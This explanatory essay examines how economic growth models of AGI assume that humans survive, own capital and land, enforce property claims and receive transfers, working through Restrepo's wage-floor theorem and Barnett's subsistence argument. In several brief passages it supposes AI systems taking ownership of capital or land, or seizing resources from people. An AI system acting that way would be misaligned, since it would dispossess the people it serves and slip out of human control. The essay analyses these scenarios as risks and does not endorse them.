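# Human survival and welfare as assumptions in economic models of advanced AI

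## Where people enter an economic model of advanced AI

Economic models of advanced AI use equations to describe an economy in which machines can do most or all of the work that people now do for pay. Economists use them to work out how fast such an economy would grow, what would happen to wages, and how much income would go to the owners of machines. The equations come from the older theory of economic growth, along with several assumptions about people. The assumptions are that people stay alive, that they own the machines and can keep what they own, and that firms produce things for them. These assumptions do little harm when the economy runs on human work, but much of what a model implies about human income depends on them once the economy can run without that work.

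The technology is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of economically valuable work that people do. Some economists define it differently. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) applies the term only to intellectual work and separately assumes that robots capable of any physical job will follow soon after. AI had not reached this level by late 2026, but that November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models could succeed half of the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

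### The parts of a growth model

The two standard inputs in a growth model are labour (L), which is human work, and capital (K), which covers machines, buildings, computing power and other assets. A production function, Y = F(K, L), gives the output Y that firms get from any combination of the two. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output.

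Then come prices. The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, and in a competitive market that is what the input earns. If one more hour of work adds 30 dollars of output, a firm will pay anything up to 30 dollars for it, and with rivals bidding for the same worker the wage ends up there. The same reasoning sets the rental price of a machine. With a wage w and a rental price r, constant returns guarantee that the payments add up to output exactly:

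Y = wL + rK

The labour share of income, wL/Y, and the capital share, rK/Y, always sum to one, so any share that labour loses goes to the owners of capital. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, relies on this identity throughout and starts from a 60/40 split between wages and capital income.

A third quantity, the human share, is the fraction of total income that people receive by any route, including wages, ownership and transfers. Neither of the other two fractions measures this. Where people own everything, the human share is 100 percent by definition, which is why growth theorists have not needed a symbol for it.

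People themselves appear in the model as a household. Acemoglu (2024), in *Economic Growth Lectures 2-3*, slides for a course at MIT, sets out the usual arrangement: households supply the labour, and they also own the capital stock and rent it to firms. A later set of slides, Acemoglu (2023), in *Economic Growth Lectures 5-6*, has the household's budget in one line:

change in a = (r − n)a + w − c

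Here a is assets per person, n is the population growth rate and c is consumption per person. Assets per person grow with the return on assets and with the wage. They shrink with consumption and with population growth, which spreads the same assets over more people. The household chooses its consumption over time to maximize utility, a number that represents how well off consumption makes it. Simpler models leave out this choice. In the automation model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2025), the economy invests a fixed fraction of output and consumes the rest.

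Some models also have a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who chooses for everyone so as to maximise total welfare. MIT's *14.05 Lecture Notes* describe the planner as a "benevolent dictator" who allocates all resources. The device is useful because, under certain assumptions, competitive markets arrive at the same allocation. The notes warn that talk of a benevolent planner means nothing until the economist has specified the households' preferences. The planner therefore takes into account only the welfare of those the economist has included in the formula.

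### Why wages can shrink relative to output

Korinek compresses economic history into three production functions. Before industry it was Y = A·F(T, L), where A is technology and T is land, a fixed factor: an input that investment cannot multiply, and whose earnings economists call rent. In the industrial age it became Y = A·F(K, L). Investment could multiply machines but not workers, labour became the bottleneck, and average wages in advanced countries rose about twentyfold along with output. With AGI and capable robots, the function is

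Y = A·F(K, L + M)

where M stands for AI computing power and robots. The plus sign is the whole difference. A unit of M does what a unit of L does, so the two must earn the same, and firms can go on adding M for as long as it pays.

Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call this kind of input "artificial labour". It resembles labour because it performs tasks that would otherwise need a worker, and capital because somebody can buy it, copy it and collect what it earns. When it takes over a job, its owner receives the pay.

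How far wages then fall behind output depends on how easily capital and labour can replace each other, measured by the elasticity of substitution. When the elasticity is below one, the two are gross complements, and adding machines raises the share of income that goes to workers, who become relatively scarce. When it is above one, they are gross substitutes, and income shifts toward the machines' owners as machines are added. In their literature review, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025) report that the elasticity today is no greater than one. Their central question is whether AI will raise it.

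The extreme case is perfect substitution, Y = AK + BL, where A and B now stand for the productivity of machines and of people. The labour share is BL/(AK + BL). If people produce 10 and machines produce 90, the labour share is 10 percent. If the number of machines then grows until they produce 990, the share falls to 1 percent. The economy is now ten times the size, but the wage has not changed and people still earn 10 in total.

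In the intermediate case, machines compete with people but are imperfect substitutes for them. Trammell and Korinek use a standard formula with a parameter ρ, which is negative for gross complements, between 0 and 1 for imperfect substitutes and equal to 1 for perfect substitutes. The labour share is proportional to (BL/Y) raised to the power ρ, where BL is effective labour and Y is output. If ρ is 0.5 and capital raises output a hundredfold while labour stays fixed, the labour share falls to a tenth of its previous level but the wage rises tenfold. A collapsing labour share therefore doesn't prove that workers are poorer. For this reason, a model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) has separate thresholds for the wage level and the labour share.

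Wages can also fall outright. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy with two sectors, one that runs on robots alone and one where people work with equipment. Once robots are efficient enough to be worth building, each further improvement in them draws capital out of the human sector, leaving each worker with less equipment. If capital's exponent in the human sector's production function is one third, doubling the productivity of robots lowers the wage by 29 percent, unless the technology that people use improves enough to offset this.

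Jones presents a serious counterargument, a model in which a machine can replace a person completely within a task, but the tasks are complements, so the economy needs all of them. Each year firms automate a constant fraction of the tasks still left to people. The share of tasks done by people approaches zero, yet labour can still earn two thirds of GDP because the few remaining tasks are scarce and essential. As Jones points out, this is only a limiting result. It also requires some human tasks to remain at every date, so it no longer holds if AI can do them all.

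Korinek, Jones and colleagues use the same structure to project the economy to 2030. In their "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by then, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI, and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Total wages are then about 60 percent of what GDP would have been without AI (0.45 × 1.32), almost the same as workers would have earned without it. Nearly all the gain goes to capital, whose income is 81 percent higher. This scenario is well short of AGI. In the model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025), the labour share converges to zero with AGI and ever-growing computing power.

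### Five premises about people

As long as people live mainly on wages, the labour share is a fair guide to how they are doing. When it nears zero, everything turns on the other ways income can reach them. For people taken as a group, the accounting is

H = wL + θrK + T

where H is the income that people receive, θ is the fraction of the capital that they own, and T is whatever they get, on balance, from owners who are not people. The human share is H/Y. Economists rarely write the equation this way, because they normally set θ to 1 and T to zero without remark.

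The *survival premise* is the assumption that the human population continues whatever happens to its income or safety. Models usually make this assumption through L, the labour supply. Trammell and Korinek hold L constant, as does Jones in the automation model, while Korinek, Jones and colleagues let the labour force grow by 0.33 percent a year, within the range of official US projections. The population does not respond to the wage in any of these models. In the pre-industrial model, by Korinek's account, people multiplied until their marginal product equalled subsistence, the income a person needs to stay alive, and any further growth in numbers brought hunger and death. Economists dropped the link between wages and population for the industrial age because labour grew so slowly that they could treat it as given. That simplification was harmless with wages at twenty times subsistence, but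 it is much less so in a model where wages might fall a long way. A few economists do make survival a variable. In Jones's planner problem, for example, the value of the future is multiplied by 1 − δ, where δ is the probability that AI kills everyone.

The *ownership premise* holds that people, not AI systems, own the capital and the land. It appears as the term ra, the return on assets, in the household's budget and as θ = 1 in the accounting above. Korinek, Jones and colleagues write that the returns "accrue to capital's owners" and take their capital supply from a model of household saving, so the owners are presumably people. The equations would be the same if the owners were AI systems. A clearer example is Edhan and Hellman's condition for automation to reach "breakaway", the point at which savings out of the income of capital and artificial labour can pay for all further automation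 without workers' savings. The condition depends on how much of each kind of income its recipients save, not on whether the recipients are people.

The *enforcement premise* is the assumption that human property claims and taxes continue to be enforced. The standard model has no symbol for this premise but builds it in by giving a household with assets a the full return ra every year. One could multiply ra by a fraction e, the part that owners manage to collect, and the standard model would be the case e = 1. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) note that voluntary trade presupposes the law of property, contract and agency, which people built for dealings among people. One option they discuss is legal personhood for AI agents, with assets in an agent's own name that a court could seize to pay damages. Such a law would strengthen enforcement against the agents, and it would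 also bring θ below 1.

The *transfer premise* is that those who receive the income will pass some of it to people who do not. If people own everything, taxes and benefits cancel out across the group, so T is zero and transfers matter only for individuals. If AI systems own part of the capital, T can be positive and may be people's only income. Korinek thinks "a small sliver" of the output from AGI, paid to workers who lose their market value, could leave everyone better off, though he says the politics may be hard. In the extreme scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP would hold the income of cognitive workers (those in management, professional, sales and office jobs) at its level without AI. Their model contains no such transfer. They note that redistribution on this scale in response to a new technology has no precedent, and that in past episodes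 redistribution mostly did not happen on its own.

The last assumption is the *consumer premise*, that output is produced for people and valued by human preferences. It enters a model through the utility function u(c), where c is what a person consumes. Simpler models with a fixed saving rate have no utility function, so the premise is only the label "consumption" on the output that the economy does not invest. Hadfield and Koh describe how the premise could weaken even while people still control their money. AI agents that shop on someone's behalf will follow that person's wishes imperfectly. The errors cancel out if they are random and each buyer is small, but if the agents share a bias, for example toward certain marketplaces, prices stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Ely and Szentes in which human consumption falls to zero.

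### One economy, three patterns of ownership

Take an economy with an output of 100, of which 60 is wages and 40 is capital income. People receive all of it. AGI arrives and output rises to 1,000, with 10 in wages and 990 in capital income. Staying alive costs people 20 in total. (The numbers are invented, and the wage bill has fallen outright, as it can when capital moves from equipment to robots.)

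| Capital that people own | Wages | Capital income to people | Total to people | Human share | Labour share | Covers the 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 100% | 1% | Yes |
| Half | 10 | 495 | 505 | 50.5% | 1% | Yes |
| None | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 1% | No |

The labour share is 1 percent in every row. People are ten times richer than before AGI in the first row and about five times richer in the second. In the third, they cannot feed themselves and die. An economist who knew the production function and could predict output and wages exactly still could not tell which row people were in.

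People need 10 on top of their wages to survive, and owning just over 1 percent of the capital would supply it. Owning about 9 percent would give them the 100 they had before. The example therefore offers a strong case for optimism, because in a rich enough economy a small share of the capital is plenty. In the bottom row, a tax of just over 1 percent on capital income would also supply the 10, if somebody levied it and the owners paid.

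But the same arithmetic can also leave people worse off. If they own all the capital on paper but can collect less than 1 percent of what it earns, they are effectively in the bottom row. If they own and collect everything as a group, but nine people in ten own no capital, those nine tenths earn 9 in wages and need 18 to live. Most of humanity then dies even in the first row, unless the remaining tenth supports them. The table's calculation of who survives depends on the unstated assumption that people share what the group receives.

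A conventional growth model fixes L by assumption, so after the deaths in the third row it would still show 10 in wages going to workers who had died because they could not afford food. Survival becomes a result of the model only if the economist adds a rule that makes population depend on income.

### Premises, results and forecasts

Economists state some of their premises openly. Korinek says he takes AGI as given for the sake of clarity. Korinek, Jones and colleagues list catastrophic risks and political economy among the forces they leave out, and say that either could matter in any of their scenarios. Other premises are only implicit in the equations. Economists who hold the labour force, L, constant say so, but they don't mention that this also assumes humans survive. Restrepo numbers two premises about technology but leaves the ownership of land and other scarce inputs to a footnote: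 "we own these other factors just as we own labor." The AI researcher Jan Kulveit has accused the field of leaving premises like these unstated.

An unstated premise may be true, but readers cannot tell which results depend on it. The labour share falls under gross substitution whoever owns the machines, because that result follows from the production function. The claim that people get richer does depend on the premise, because it requires θ to be well above zero and an owner who can collect the income.

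Both results are conditional. If the premises hold, the conclusion follows, so a critic can refute either result only by finding a mistake in the derivation. A forecast also asserts that the premises will hold, so a critic can reject it while accepting all the algebra. The people who build these models are mostly careful about the difference. Korinek, Jones and colleagues write that their scenarios "are not predictions" and attach no probabilities to them. Trammell and Korinek also decline to give probabilities and make no forecast of the human share, but they do make one about growth and the labour share. They argue that as long as machines that can do all work are possible at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them profitable, so rapid growth with a plummeting labour share "will likely prevail at some point in the future."

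## Restrepo's model: wages after AGI and the claim that workers cannot lose as a group

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who specialises in automation, wrote *We Won't be Missed* for a conference volume on the economics of transformative AI. He proves that the labour share of income falls toward zero once AGI exists and computing power is abundant enough, but that workers' total wages never drop below their level before AGI. The fall in the labour share follows from assumptions about technology. Restrepo concludes from the result on total wages that AGI "cannot make us collectively worse off", but this broader conclusion also depends on premises about people.

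### Work by people and work by computers

In the model, the economy produces output by completing many types of work, from growing food to judging court cases. People and computers can both contribute to each type:

X = L + Q/α

Here X is the amount of one type of work done, L is the number of people doing it, Q is the computing power that firms assign to it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one person. If α is 1,000, 5,000 units of computing power do the work of five people. If nobody knows how to automate the work, α is infinite and computers add nothing. A production function F, with constant returns to scale, turns all the completed work into output. Each person has a skill that suits some types of work and not others, and the number of people with each skill is fixed.

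Restrepo then adds two premises. The first is that AGI arrives, which he defines as α becoming finite for every type of work, meaning that enough computing power could automate any of it. For physical work, he counts energy as part of Q and assumes that computers can control whatever machines they need. He also includes work that seems to need a human touch, on the grounds that "quantity has a quality all its own". His example is an AI therapist that knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. Such a system might use a huge amount of computing power, but α would still be finite.

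The other premise is that total computing power is finite at any date but grows without limit. By the estimates Restrepo cites, the world's computers could perform about 10^15 operations a second in 1980 and 10^18 in 2007. They can now perform about 10^21 and might reach 10^54 in the long run. A human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18. (Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune article, *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10^18 as the total for all human brains combined, but the chapter gives it as the upper estimate for one brain.) At the upper estimate, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^27 operations a second, which is eight million times what today's computers can do but a negligible fraction of 10^54.

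The chapter's discussants, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), doubt that computing power will keep growing like this. In *Discussion*, they point out that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. If chips and algorithms both stop improving, more computing power will require proportionally more spending, and total computing power might level off. The labour share would then stop falling before it reached zero.

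### Why output becomes a sum

Restrepo divides work into *bottleneck* and *supplementary* work. Work is a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or its marginal product, also grows without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples.

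AI ends up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the amount of it would stay roughly constant while the rest of the economy grew, because the number of people is fixed. Its marginal product would rise until it exceeded the value of the computing power needed to do the work, and firms would then automate it. Comparative advantage therefore does not keep any bottleneck work exclusively human, although people may go on doing some of it alongside AI. Supplementary work can remain entirely human, because its value may never rise enough to justify the computing power.

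Once AI is doing all the bottleneck work, a person in one of those jobs is interchangeable with α units of computing power, so the economy in effect has a single pool of resources. With constant returns, output is proportional to the size of that pool. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skill, this gives

Y = A(Q + C·H)

where H is the number of workers and A is the output from one more unit of computing power. C is what Restrepo calls a worker's compute-equivalent units, meaning the computing power needed to replace that worker in whichever of their possible jobs is most expensive to automate. Workers go to that job because it is where they save the most computing power.

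In an invented example, an economy has two jobs, both bottlenecks, and output is √(X₁X₂). There are 100 workers who can do either job. Without computers, 50 people do each job, output is 50 and the wage is 0.5. Then AGI arrives, along with 9,600 units of computing power. Replacing a worker takes 1 unit in the first job and 4 in the second, so all 100 workers move to the second and save 400 units. Added to the 9,600, this makes a pool of 10,000 units. Output is highest when firms split the pool evenly between the jobs, which yields 5,000 units of the first kind of work and 1,250 of the second. Output is then 2,500, or 0.25 per unit in the pool, so A is 0.25.

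### The wage and the labour share

A worker's marginal product, and so the wage, is now the value of the computing power that the worker saves:

wage = A × C

In the example, the wage is 0.25 × 4 = 1, twice the wage before AGI. But the wage then stops growing. If computing power increases from 9,600 to 999,600 units, output rises a hundredfold to 250,000, but the wage is still 1 and the labour share falls from 4 percent to 0.04 percent.

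More efficient AI doesn't lower the wage either, as long as it improves equally at every job. If the computing power needed to replace a worker halves in both jobs, each worker saves half as much computing power, but each unit is worth twice as much. Workers gain in the example only because the two jobs take different amounts of computing power to automate. If both took 4 units, the wage after AGI would be 0.5, the same as before.

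People who do supplementary work that firms have not automated earn less than A × C, because firms would automate the work if the wage were higher. Restrepo thinks this work could provide stable and familiar jobs, but not rising pay.

In general, the labour share can be no higher than the human part of the pool:

labour share ≤ C·H / (Q + C·H)

As Q grows without limit, this goes to zero. If each worker's C equals the upper estimate for a brain, and all eight billion people count as workers, the share would be at most about one part in 10^26 when computing power reached 10^54. But it could stay above 1 percent until total computing power was about 800 million times today's level. These figures are very rough, because the computing power needed to do someone's job might be far more or far less than their brain uses.

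The result also depends on the premise that AI can do everything. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that α is infinite for some essential physical work. With a standard production function, the labour share then settles at a positive constant. If α is very large but finite for that work, the labour share still falls, but later. In Bara's numerical example, AI takes over cognitive work after about 12 years and physical work after about 92, and the labour share stays near one half in between.

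*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a different objection, that people will have to direct and check what AI agents do. It concludes that without enough human oversight, the agents' output would include "counterfeit utility" that erodes the capital stock, so the economy would be worse off without people. If checking does require people, it is a job with an infinite α, and the first premise is false.

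Thompson and colleagues raise the case of athletes, whom computers cannot replace because spectators value human struggle and achievement. They don't think this undermines the main results, since output can grow without limit as long as AI can do enough of the other work. In his conference slides, *We Won't Be Missed*, Restrepo similarly doubts that anything people value for cultural reasons can be a bottleneck. He argues that even if everyone prized some human art form without limit, only a select few would earn growing wages from it.

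### The no-AGI zone

Under Restrepo's Proposition 6, total wages never fall below their pre-AGI level once AGI begins to arrive. His intuitive explanation is that people could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and live there as they did before.

The proof assumes that competitive markets arrange production efficiently, so no rearrangement can raise total output. Suppose 1 percent of the workers, with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce, left to produce everything in the old way. Because of constant returns, they would make 1 percent of what the whole economy made before AGI. Labour was the only input then, so all output was wages, and the group would produce 1 percent of the old wage bill. The AGI economy would lose the group's marginal product, which is 1 percent of the current wage bill. Since the move cannot raise total output, this loss must be at least as large as what the group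 produces, so the current wage bill is at least as large as the old one.

In the two-job example, suppose two workers leave and take one job each. Together they produce 1 in the zone, and the AGI economy loses the 2 it was paying them. Moving would leave them worse off, and in the model nobody moves. The zone is only a way to show that wages cannot have fallen below the old level.

Herbert Simon published a simple version of this idea in 1965, according to Digitopoly's blog post *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). In *Robot Arithmetic* (2017), Caselli and Manning prove a more general version, in which better technology raises the average wage if returns to scale are constant, markets are competitive, the interest rate doesn't change and investment goods don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods. In these models, labour is the only input whose supply the economy cannot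 increase, so the gains go to workers.

Simon thought technology could lower wages in one case, where new methods needed so much more capital that capital became scarce and interest rates rose sharply. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) describe a related mechanism in *Uneven Growth*, showing that automation can raise the returns to wealth while wages stagnate. That cannot happen to people in the no-AGI zone of Restrepo's 2025 chapter, because its model has no capital apart from computing power. They need no tractors or workshops, so they are unaffected by how much the AGI economy would pay for the steel used to make them.

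The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss this gap in their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell says that wages could fall because investors would rather make AI productive than make people productive. Wages fall for the same reason in Trammell and Korinek's two-sector economy, where better robots draw equipment away from human workers. Proposition 6 does not contradict their result, because it applies to an economy in which workers have no equipment.

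### Land and other scarce inputs

Restrepo concedes that the proof works only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also uses some other finite resource, the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for it, and "the logic breaks down". He made the same concession a few months earlier in a conference draft, *We Wont be Missed* (Restrepo 2025). In the later version, he adds that AGI would help to expand the supply of things like land and energy. He also replies, in the footnote that assumes people own these inputs just as they own their labour, that the sum of wages and the returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise even if the supply did not expand.

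The footnote's mathematics is sound. The proof is the same as before, except that the 1 percent who leave take 1 percent of the land. They can then produce 1 percent of the old output, and the AGI economy loses 1 percent of current wages and rents. So wages and rents together must at least equal the old output.

Wages by themselves have no such floor. In another invented economy, output is the square root of the product of land and work. The economy starts with 100 units of land and 100 workers, and AI then adds the equivalent of 9,900 more workers.

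| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total wages | 50 | 5 |
| Land rent | 50 | 500 |
| Income from computing power | 0 | 495 |
| Wages plus rent | 100 | 505 |

Wages fall by 90 percent, from 50 to 5, while wages and rent together rise fivefold from 100. If people own all the land, they are much richer as a group, even if they own no computing power. They would need about 19 percent of the rent to keep their original income of 100. If AI systems came to own the land, people would have only their wages of 5.

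So the footnote replaces a theorem about wages with one that depends on the ownership premise. Short of slavery, people cannot lose ownership of their own labour, but they can sell land, lose it to creditors or have it taken from them, and many own none to begin with. In the example, the earnings of a worker without land fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the worker gains nothing from the rise in rents unless the landowners share it.

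Restrepo's other reply, that AGI would expand the supply of scarce inputs, is plausible, but he does not estimate how much the supply would grow. In the example, land would have to increase a hundredfold to bring the wage back to 0.5, because AI has increased the amount of work a hundredfold. In the chapter computing power grows without limit, so every other scarce input would have to do the same. Thompson and colleagues make essentially this point about rare earth minerals, writing that to recover Restrepo's results, AI would have to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Caselli and Manning had used the same example in 2017, arguing that if robots required a rare earth, the gains from new technology might go to whoever owned it.

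### A fixed population and a protected zone

Restrepo's model assumes survival by keeping H, the number of people, the same before and after AGI. Simon began his book by asking what had happened to horses. Their numbers fell when demand for them fell, and he argued that this need not happen to workers. Restrepo's model rules it out by holding H fixed. Without this assumption, Proposition 6 can fail even if each worker's wage rises. In the two-job example, AGI raises total wages from 50 to 100, but if a disaster killed more than half the workers, the total would fall below 50 even though each survivor earned twice the old wage. Restrepo mentions reducing existential risks as something AI might work on, but his equations include no such risk.

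The assumption that every worker receives their marginal product relies on the enforcement premise. Thompson and colleagues question this assumption because they worry that extreme inequality could give the shareholders of AI companies overwhelming political power, and that incomes might then depend on something other than marginal products. In that case, wages could be lower than Proposition 6 allows, even if people were just as productive.

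The proof doesn't need people to retreat to a no-AGI zone, but the argument can naturally be read as a promise that they could if they had to. Lichtenberg's article presents it as saying that AI cannot make people collectively poorer because they could always go back to producing as they did before. They might not be able to, because such a zone would need land, materials and some protection against anyone who wanted them. In the podcast, Benzell compares the argument to the old idea that anybody can go into the forest, take some wood and make a knife, and says a powerful AI "might need that wood first". Fradkin calls the idea that people could simply recreate their own economy "ridiculous", and imagines AI systems using up the Earth's resources to explore space.

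The AGI economy might outbid the zone for land and wood, or it might simply take them. The first can happen even with perfect property rights. If people own the land, high prices make them richer as a group, as the footnote implies, but this doesn't help them if the land is taken. Both critics reject the argument for a guarantee, but they still expect wages to rise if there is no apocalypse. On that assumption, Benzell put the chance that average real wages would be higher a century after AGI than they are today at about 70 percent, and Fradkin put it at about 80 percent.

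### Losses that the theorem allows

Proposition 6 compares wages after AGI with wages in an economy that has no computing power. Today's economy has plenty of computing power and has already automated some work, so Thompson and colleagues say it is unclear whether moving from today's partial automation to full automation would benefit workers.

The two-job example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the economy has its 9,600 units of computing power but AI can do only the first job. All 100 workers do the second, where they are scarce and essential. Output is about 980 and total wages are about 490. Once AI can do the second job as well, output rises to 2,500 and total wages fall to 100. Workers as a group lose about four fifths of their income, but Proposition 6 still holds because 100 is more than the 50 they earned when there were no computers.

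In Restrepo's analysis, wages can fall during the transition. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay for a particular skill may decline for a time. If the main constraint is the discovery of new algorithms, firms automate work as soon as AI can do it, and total wages can drop suddenly. In this case, wages for a given skill always fall when AI learns the last type of work that people with that skill can do. Until then, those workers may earn far more than they will in the long run, because their work is among the last that AI learns to do.

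AGI can also leave some workers permanently worse off than before. Suppose that, in the two-job example, 50 people can only do the first job and 50 can only do the second. All of them earn 0.5 before AGI. Afterwards, each worker in the first group saves 1 unit of computing power and earns 0.25, while each worker in the second saves 4 and earns 1. Total wages rise from 50 to 62.5, but half the workers earn 50 percent less. Caselli and Manning observe that a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers so that everybody gains, though they warn that this may be politically difficult. Turning a gain for workers as a group into a gain for each worker would therefore require the transfer premise.

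### Whose preferences the production function contains

Thompson and colleagues also object to the production function. Restrepo's F combines production with utility, which most models keep separate, and in his slides he describes what it produces as "output or utility". Constant returns to scale must therefore hold for people's preferences as well as for production, which the discussants doubt. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on some things, such as health care, education and entertainment. They can have enough of some goods, and they value others, known as positional goods, by comparison with what their neighbours have. Some people also want fulfilling work for its own sake, which full automation might take away.

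The proof that uses the no-AGI zone assumes that 1 percent of the people can recreate 1 percent of the old economy, including its welfare, which may be impossible with positional goods. A family that felt well off with a car and a three-bedroom house before AGI might feel poor with the same car and house next to an economy a thousand times richer.

Combining production and preferences also hides the consumer premise. Restrepo calls feeding and sheltering people a bottleneck because the economy could not keep growing without it. But when AI can do all the work, growth depends on feeding people only if output is defined as what people value. Fradkin raises the possibility that people and AI systems would put different values on something like space exploration, which can absorb any amount of computing power. If F reflected the preferences of AI systems, output could grow without limit while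 including very little that people wanted. The labour share would still go to zero and Proposition 6 would still hold, but the wages it guarantees would be measured in output that people might have no use for.

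## Wages below the cost of living when land and energy are scarce

Restrepo's floor under total wages can fail when land or energy is scarce. Barnett (2025) bases a forecast on that case in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay published in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2025. He guesses that there is about a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100 years. He claims that people could not then live on their wages alone, but he does not predict that they will starve, because they could have other income.

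### How more AI workers lower the wage

Barnett starts from a standard production function, Y = A·L^a·K^b, where a and b are positive and add up to one or less. The wage is labour's marginal product:

wage = a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b

Since a is less than one, the exponent on L is negative, so more labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. AGI counts as labour here because it does whatever a worker does. In the short run, AI systems might multiply much faster than the factories, roads and railways they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US rail network would be a huge project. But Barnett himself calls this version of the argument imprecise, because AI would also help build infrastructure and speed up research.

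His main argument adds land, W:

Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, with a + b + c = 1

Doubling labour, capital and land together would double output. But investment can double only labour and capital, and if land stays the same, output less than doubles and each worker's marginal product falls. Land here stands for any essential fixed factor, including energy. Suppose, for illustration, that the exponents on labour, capital and land in the production function are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, output grows only about 500-fold and the wage falls by about half.

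Scarce farmland held wages down in the same way before the Industrial Revolution, but wages could not stay below subsistence then, because hunger reduced the number of workers until wages recovered. Barnett points out that AGI removes this limit. If AI does 99.9 percent of the work, the death of half the human workforce reduces the supply of labour by only 0.05 percent, and wages hardly rise. Owners can keep adding AI systems until the wage falls to the cost of running one. He expects this to be less than the cost of keeping a person alive, because an AI that never gets tired would do more work than a person even if it used energy no more efficiently than a brain.

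Better technology (a higher A) raises wages. Barnett thinks this could outweigh the scarcity of land for many years after AGI arrives, as it did after the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows near its physical limits, adding more AI systems lowers wages again.

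How soon wages reach subsistence depends a great deal on whether farmers can grow food with less land. Suppose that labour (including AI) and capital grow by 20 percent a year and A grows by 1 percent. With the exponents above, the wage falls by about 0.8 percent a year, and a worker who now earns twenty times subsistence would not get down to it for about 360 years. This calculation measures the wage in output of all kinds. Measured in land, it falls much faster. The rent on a unit of land is cY/W and the wage is aY/L, so

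wage / rent = (a/c) × (W/L)

Technology (A) drops out of the equation because a higher A raises wages and rents by the same percentage. The plot of land that a day's pay can rent therefore shrinks as fast as the number of workers grows. If food required a fixed plot and nothing else, the same worker would fall to subsistence in about 16 years. Real farming is somewhere in between, since better seeds and greenhouses can save land. Korinek (2024), in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, likewise warns that human labour may become cheaper relative to energy, food and housing. Workers may therefore struggle to afford food even if goods in general become cheap.

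### The basis for the two estimates

Barnett's two probabilities are guesses, not results calculated from his equations. He says that the first may look alarmingly high but seems somewhat low to him. It reflects his tentative hope that new technology will keep human work valuable for a while, and it also allows for laws that protect workers, customers who prefer to deal with people, and reluctance to trust AI with management. He gives no separate probability that AGI will arrive by either date, so it is hard to tell how much of the remaining two thirds comes from the chance that AGI arrives late.

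The 100-year estimate also goes beyond the argument for it. Barnett is pessimistic about the long run mainly because he expects innovation to run into physical limits, which he believes are still far away. For wages to fall so far by 2125, AI would have to use up most of the possible innovation within a century, or land and energy would have to become very scarce well before that. Either could happen if growth is fast enough, but he does not estimate how long it would take. His argument supports the dates much less well than it supports the conditional claim that wages fall if AI systems keep multiplying, essential resources do not, and technology stops improving.

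### Comparative advantage

Economists often reply to forecasts like this one that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if making it means giving up less of other goods than it would for somebody else. Here is an invented example with two producers and two goods:

| | Reports per day | Drawings per day | Cost of one report |
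|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 200 | 2 drawings |
| Person | 10 | 5 | Half a drawing |

The AI is better at both jobs, but the person has a comparative advantage in reports. If each spends half the day on each job, together they make 55 reports and 102.5 drawings. If the person instead writes reports all day, while the AI spends 45 percent of its day on reports and the rest on drawings, they still make 55 reports but also make 110 drawings, 7.5 more in the same hours.

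Trade can divide that gain between the two producers. At a price of one drawing per report, the person sells five reports and ends up with five reports and five drawings, instead of five and 2.5. The AI's owner ends up with 50 reports and 105 drawings, instead of 50 and 100. Any price between half a drawing and two drawings per report leaves both better off. This argument holds however good the AI gets, as long as the two producers give up different numbers of drawings to make a report.

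But the example doesn't contain a wage in dollars or in food. To find one, we need to know what an AI system costs. If there are plenty of AI systems doing both jobs, competition sets the price of a report at a hundredth of an AI's daily rental. The person writes ten reports and so earns a tenth of the rental. Suppose that food costs $5 a day:

| Daily rental of an AI | Price of a report | Person's daily wage | Buys enough food? |
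|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $100 | Yes |
| $100 | $1 | $10 | Yes |
| $10 | 10 cents | $1 | No |

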